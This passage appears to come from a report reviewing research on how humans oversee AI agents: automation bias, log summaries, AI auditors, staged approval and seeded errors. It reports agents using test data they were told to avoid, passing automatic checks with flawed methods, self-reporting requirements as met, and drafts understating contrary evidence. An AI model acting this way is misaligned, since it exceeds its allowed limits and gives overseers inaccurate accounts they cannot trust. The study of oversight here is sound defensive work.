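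Requiring one group of physicians to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer did not improve their performance. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

As in the mammography study, part of the drop in accuracy comes from losing good advice. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which may have made the sounds harder to classify. The AI was always wrong in that block, so physicians could be right only if they rejected its answer, and they were right more than half of the time. Even so, most of them didn't conclude that the system had failed.

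With so few physicians, a 13-point gap in one block could be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that judging first didn't help much than that it does harm. Judging first may have failed because the physicians' own first answers weren't reliable enough. Neely notes that 38% of them were still in training. A physician who misclassified a sound and then saw the AI make the same mistake would have had less reason to reconsider than one who hadn't yet committed to an answer. Neely also notes that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A gradual decline would probably be even harder to notice.

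### Better detection or more objections?

Of these remedies, only warnings have been tested in a way that separates better detection from a greater readiness to object, and the results conflict. Sensitivity (d′) rose by about 0.4 in the first two of Vicente and Matute's three experiments and fell slightly in the third. The criterion, which is lower when people object more readily, fell in all three, but by very little in the last. A warning probably makes people somewhat readier to reject advice, but it may or may not help them choose which advice to reject.

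The cockpit experiment compared the groups' training results only for the panel's failures. Students who had learned about automation bias obeyed fewer wrong instructions, but they might also have ignored more correct ones. In that case, the training would only have made them more ready to reject instructions, without making them better at telling which were wrong. The heart-sound trial has a similar gap in its last block, where the physicians received no correct advice, so the block could not show whether they would have rejected it by mistake.

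None of these experiments involved design work. The nearest evidence is from the ship's engine bracket experiment, where an assistant's questions led one designer to correct the loads and another to make them worse. A remedy that mainly increases doubt would likely have both effects.

Judging first is also harder to arrange in design than in medicine. A physician can classify a heart sound in moments, but an engineer who wrote a full plan before opening the agent's would be doing the job the company had delegated to the agent. The engineer could instead list the main tasks and roughly estimate the schedule, which would take much less time and cover the two flaws that are hardest to see in a finished plan. However, the engineer would still have to stand by the list when the agent argued against it, which one well-prepared analyst in the farming cooperative trial failed to do.

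## Can the review be arranged so that errors come to light?

Changing what reviewers see can save them time, and an AI auditor can help them find errors they would otherwise miss. But even with this help, reviewers missed nearly half of an agent's wrong answers in one experiment and about nine tenths of the planted errors in another.

### What people miss in an agent's log

Most agents show their work as a log of the steps they took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its log lists every planned step and action beside screenshots of the browser. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three jobs at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list a website's tuna appetisers, and work out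 how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

The participants and the agent got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The participant whose pizza order was wrong had also asked for two side dishes, and believed the log's statement that three items were in the basket when there were only two.

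The agent also made choices that nobody had discussed. It assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. An engineer could miss an assumption in the booking plan in the same way.

Nobody did these jobs without the agent, so the study can't show whether the agent or its log caused the misses.

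### Three kinds of summary

In the second study, 12 people judged finished answers with the help of a summary, and could still open the full log. The summary could be a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, or a specification. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, and marked whether the agent had met each requirement. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

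| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification, but they also spent longest on it. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may just have been easier.

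Participants' explanations are more informative than these rates. Several people who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried out each one properly. For example, a flowchart of the booking plan might show the agent choosing a cache time, testing it with simulated visitors and recording the result, which sounds sensible even though the chosen time breaks the brief.

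### Faster reviews, more confident mistakes

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with an ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are again calculated from the published results.

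| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people accepted two more right answers. They caught as many wrong answers as before.

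The researchers report the size of each difference as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with ordinary log) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores within the two groups, and J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. People caught wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the new interface. Since s was about 62 seconds and J about 0.97, g was −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The value of g was 0.18 for overall accuracy and 0.85 for confidence when people accepted a wrong answer.

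These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the saving could be due to chance. The interval for accuracy, −0.52 to 0.94, is consistent with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. The calculations for time and confidence also treat each judgement as if it came from a different person, although the same 12 people made them all, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

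If the rise in confidence is real, it removes a useful warning. With the ordinary log, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have sent the least confident approvals to a second reviewer and caught some of the errors. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both cases.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. They had prepared the specifications by hand from the agent's log, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick. The interface therefore made the agent's evidence easier to find but added no independent evidence. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

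For the booking service, a specification based on the agent's account might show the ten-second rule as met. It would list the assumption about old bookings only if the agent had identified it as an assumption. An engineer could avoid part of this problem by writing the requirements from the brief before the agent starts, and by using separate tests to check which ones the plan meets. The study didn't test this approach.

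### Oversight in a working laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), written by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where a team tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh distinguish between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the agent as it runs, and steering it beforehand with instructions and limits.

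In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic test. The team found the problem only when they audited how the agent had produced the answer. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Checking only the answer can therefore mislead a reviewer, and so can checking only the process, which looked sensible in the study of summaries even when the answers were wrong.

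Another task was to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher showed how he would check such an analysis with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines didn't alternate, an earlier step had gone wrong. This check is quick, and it relies on knowledge about flies that doesn't come from the agent. But it can't expose every error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

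The team also debated how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions. An agent given short instructions has to choose the method itself and may choose badly. But writing long instructions means that scientists do much of the work themselves, and the project's supervisor worried that they could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but was more expensive to run with long ones. An engineer who listed every constraint on the booking service would face a similar trade-off, because writing the list takes some of the time the agent was meant to save.

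The fieldwork shows how experts find an agent's errors but doesn't measure how often they miss them. The team was also looking for failures and knew what a good analysis should contain, while an engineer who is keen to start building may have neither advantage.

Even a short task can produce a record that few people would read. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about where American presidents were born. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

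### An AI that audits the record

An AI auditor can read the record of an agent's work for the human reviewer. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out research projects and saves its code, data and reasoning at every step. A separate AI, the audit agent, searches this record and answers a scientist's questions about it.

To test whether the auditor helps people, the researchers had an AI write a paper about one of the system's projects, on predicting the effects of protein mutations. They then inserted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or the records, leaving out any that were very easy or almost impossible to find. They randomly assigned eight machine-learning researchers to two groups of four and gave each person the paper, the code and an hour to review the paper. One group also had the saved records and the audit agent, while the other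 could use keyword search but no AI tools.

Reviewers with the auditor found an average of 3.5 of the 36 errors (10%). The four without the auditor found one error between them, an average of 0.25 (less than 1%). The auditor's group found 14 times as many but missed about 90%. An hour may have been too short to look for 36 errors, so reviewers might miss fewer with more time.

The auditor's group reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched an inserted error, compared with 1 of 21 for the other group. The rest weren't necessarily false alarms, because the paper could have contained other errors. Nobody reviewed a version known to be sound, so the test can't measure the false-rejection rate.

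The comparison probably overstates what an auditor would add at work. Many reviewers already use an ordinary AI assistant, but the second group wasn't allowed to. That group also lacked the saved records, so the test can't separate the benefit of the records from the benefit of having an AI to search them. With only four people in each group, one or two unusually good reviewers could change the averages a lot.

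The inserted errors were also of a kind that the auditor could find by comparing the paper with the record. If it had the brief, it could find the five-minute cache in the same way, but it would have less to compare the six-week schedule with.

In another test, the auditor worked alone on lists of 50 claims from a project, half of which the researchers had altered. It scored 0.965 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of altered claims it flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. Without the records, its score fell to 0.27. This test and the previous one used different material, so their results aren't directly comparable. But checking every item on a list is probably easier than deciding what to ask about a whole paper, so it might help to have the auditor check each claim automatically instead of waiting for the reviewer's questions.

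The audit agents also helped scientists find real errors. One audit showed that the research agent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, so the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and reran the later work. Another showed that the agent had treated genes as members of the same family because their names began with the same letters.

### Does a second adviser move the problem up a level?

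A reviewer might also trust an AI auditor too much. This is less of a problem when the auditor reports an error and points to the evidence, because the reviewer can check it. In the test by Queen and colleagues, the auditor told one participant that the paper contained a statistical inconsistency. The participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the auditor withdrew the claim.

An auditor that reports nothing is harder to check. The reviewer has no passage to look up and may take the lack of a report as a sign that the plan is sound. Similarly, the medical students missed more unsafe medicines when the prescribing software gave no alert.

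Suppose an engineer working alone catches 60% of flaws. With an auditor, the engineer acts on 90% of the flaws it flags but catches only 30% of the ones it misses. If the auditor flags a share *a* of all flaws, the overall catch rate is

0.9*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*)

In this example, an auditor that flags 70% of flaws raises the catch rate to 72%, while one that flags 40% lowers it to 54%. The auditor has to flag more than half of the flaws to raise the catch rate.

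If the auditor runs on the same model as the agent, it may overlook the same errors, which would lower *a*. A company that measured *a* with obvious planted errors would then overestimate it.

The engineer could review the plan before seeing the auditor's report, so that the absence of a warning couldn't discourage a careful look. That would take longer, and making an independent judgement first didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds. Queen and colleagues didn't measure how often people missed an error because the auditor had missed it, so their test can't show how large this problem is.

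### Approval in stages

Reviewers can also approve an agent's work in stages, so that they can catch a mistake before it affects later work. In the social science system that Zhu and colleagues tested, a person approves the research question, then the method, and finally the finished study. The person sees no estimates before choosing the question and no final estimates before approving the method, so an exciting result can't influence those decisions.

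In the 200 runs of the main experiment, the staged system failed far less often than the one that ran without interruption. The gap was widest for a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rates were 16% and 88%. But the staged system also used fixed code instead of letting the AI write its own, so Zhu and colleagues did 80 more runs, 20 in each condition, to separate the effects of the two changes. The same three blinded reviewers judged all 280 runs.

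| Share of runs that failed | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

With the rows combined, human approval reduced failures from 21 of 40 runs to 13 of 40, a difference that could be due to chance. With the columns combined, fixed code reduced failures from 23 of 40 to 11 of 40, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for fixed code than for human attention, despite the paper's title. The scoring also favours human approval, since refused studies didn't count as failures.

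Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on each approval or whether different people would have made the same decision. They also don't report how often people rejected sound work.

One of their cases shows how approval and fixed code can work together. The AI tried to estimate whether a Chinese health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation in rural residents by comparing them with city residents. This method assumes that inflammation would have changed in parallel in the two groups without the scheme. A fixed statistical test showed that the groups had already diverged before the scheme began. The AI's early drafts understated this, but the person at the final stage refused to approve the study. Like the students who could check the cockpit gauges, that person had evidence that the AI hadn't written.

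An engineer could approve the booking service's list of tasks before the agent designs anything. The missing work on old bookings might be easier to notice in a one-page list than in a finished plan with a schedule and a budget. But each extra stage adds to the risk of approval fatigue.

### Measuring a review with seeded errors

A company can test its reviews by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training.

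To do this for design reviews, a manager would put known flaws into some of the agent's plans and keep a list of those plans so that nobody builds one by mistake. The flaws should include missing steps as well as broken requirements. The manager also needs some plans that independent experts have judged sound, to measure how often reviewers reject sound plans.

A test with few seeded errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval is about 50% to 69%, and with 240 of 400 it is about 55% to 65%. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many seeded errors.

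Comparing two ways of reviewing takes even more seeded errors. If a new interface raises the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the company would need about 150 seeded errors with the old interface and 150 with the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Testing a whole department's reviews is therefore more practical than scoring individual engineers.

The catch rate can also give a rough estimate of how many real flaws got through. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors and also find 9 real flaws, there were probably about 15 real flaws (9 ÷ 0.6), so about 6 got through. If the 60% comes from only 20 seeded errors, the number that got through could be from about 3 to 14.

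This estimate depends on the seeded errors being as hard to find as the real ones. In the experiment with coding agents, some hidden bugs were far easier to catch than others, so a manager could get almost any catch rate by choosing different errors. Seeding too many errors could also make reviewers unusually alert.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards whatever the company measures. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This takes less work than planting errors, but reviewers may also get faster because they know the work better.

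### Fewer plans, or a case for every option

Limiting the number of plans each person reviews would give them more time for each one. An engineer with six hours a day for reviews can spend half an hour on each of 12 plans, but only nine minutes on each of 40. Mitchell and colleagues propose, but don't test, related measures such as compulsory breaks, sharing long reviews between several people, and asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgement.

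More time would help only if reviewers used it for checks that could expose a flaw. Most of the programmers who missed hidden bugs had done some checking, but not of the right kind. A limit could even backfire if the company built the other 28 plans without any review.

The agent could also present the strongest case for each option instead of recommending one. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for consequential actions, again without testing it. In the farming cooperative trial, the agent's influence seemed to come largely from arguing for one side, so a fair account of both sides might have left more of the choice to the analysts. In the closest test, by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against an answer seemed mainly to make people more inclined to object.

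The agent would still decide which options to include, and a persuasive case could make a bad option look defensible. For example, the agent could truthfully argue that a five-minute cache reduces the load on the database, even though that cache would break a requirement in the brief. It would be safer to first remove the options that break a requirement, then ask for the best case for each one that remains.

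Researchers could test this by repeating the farming trial with two groups. In both, the agent would recommend an option chosen by a coin flip, but in one group it would first make an equally strong case for the alternative. If the coin flip influenced analysts' choices much less in that group, hearing both cases would have helped them decide for themselves. Researchers would need a separate test with seeded errors to learn whether hearing both cases also helped analysts catch flaws.
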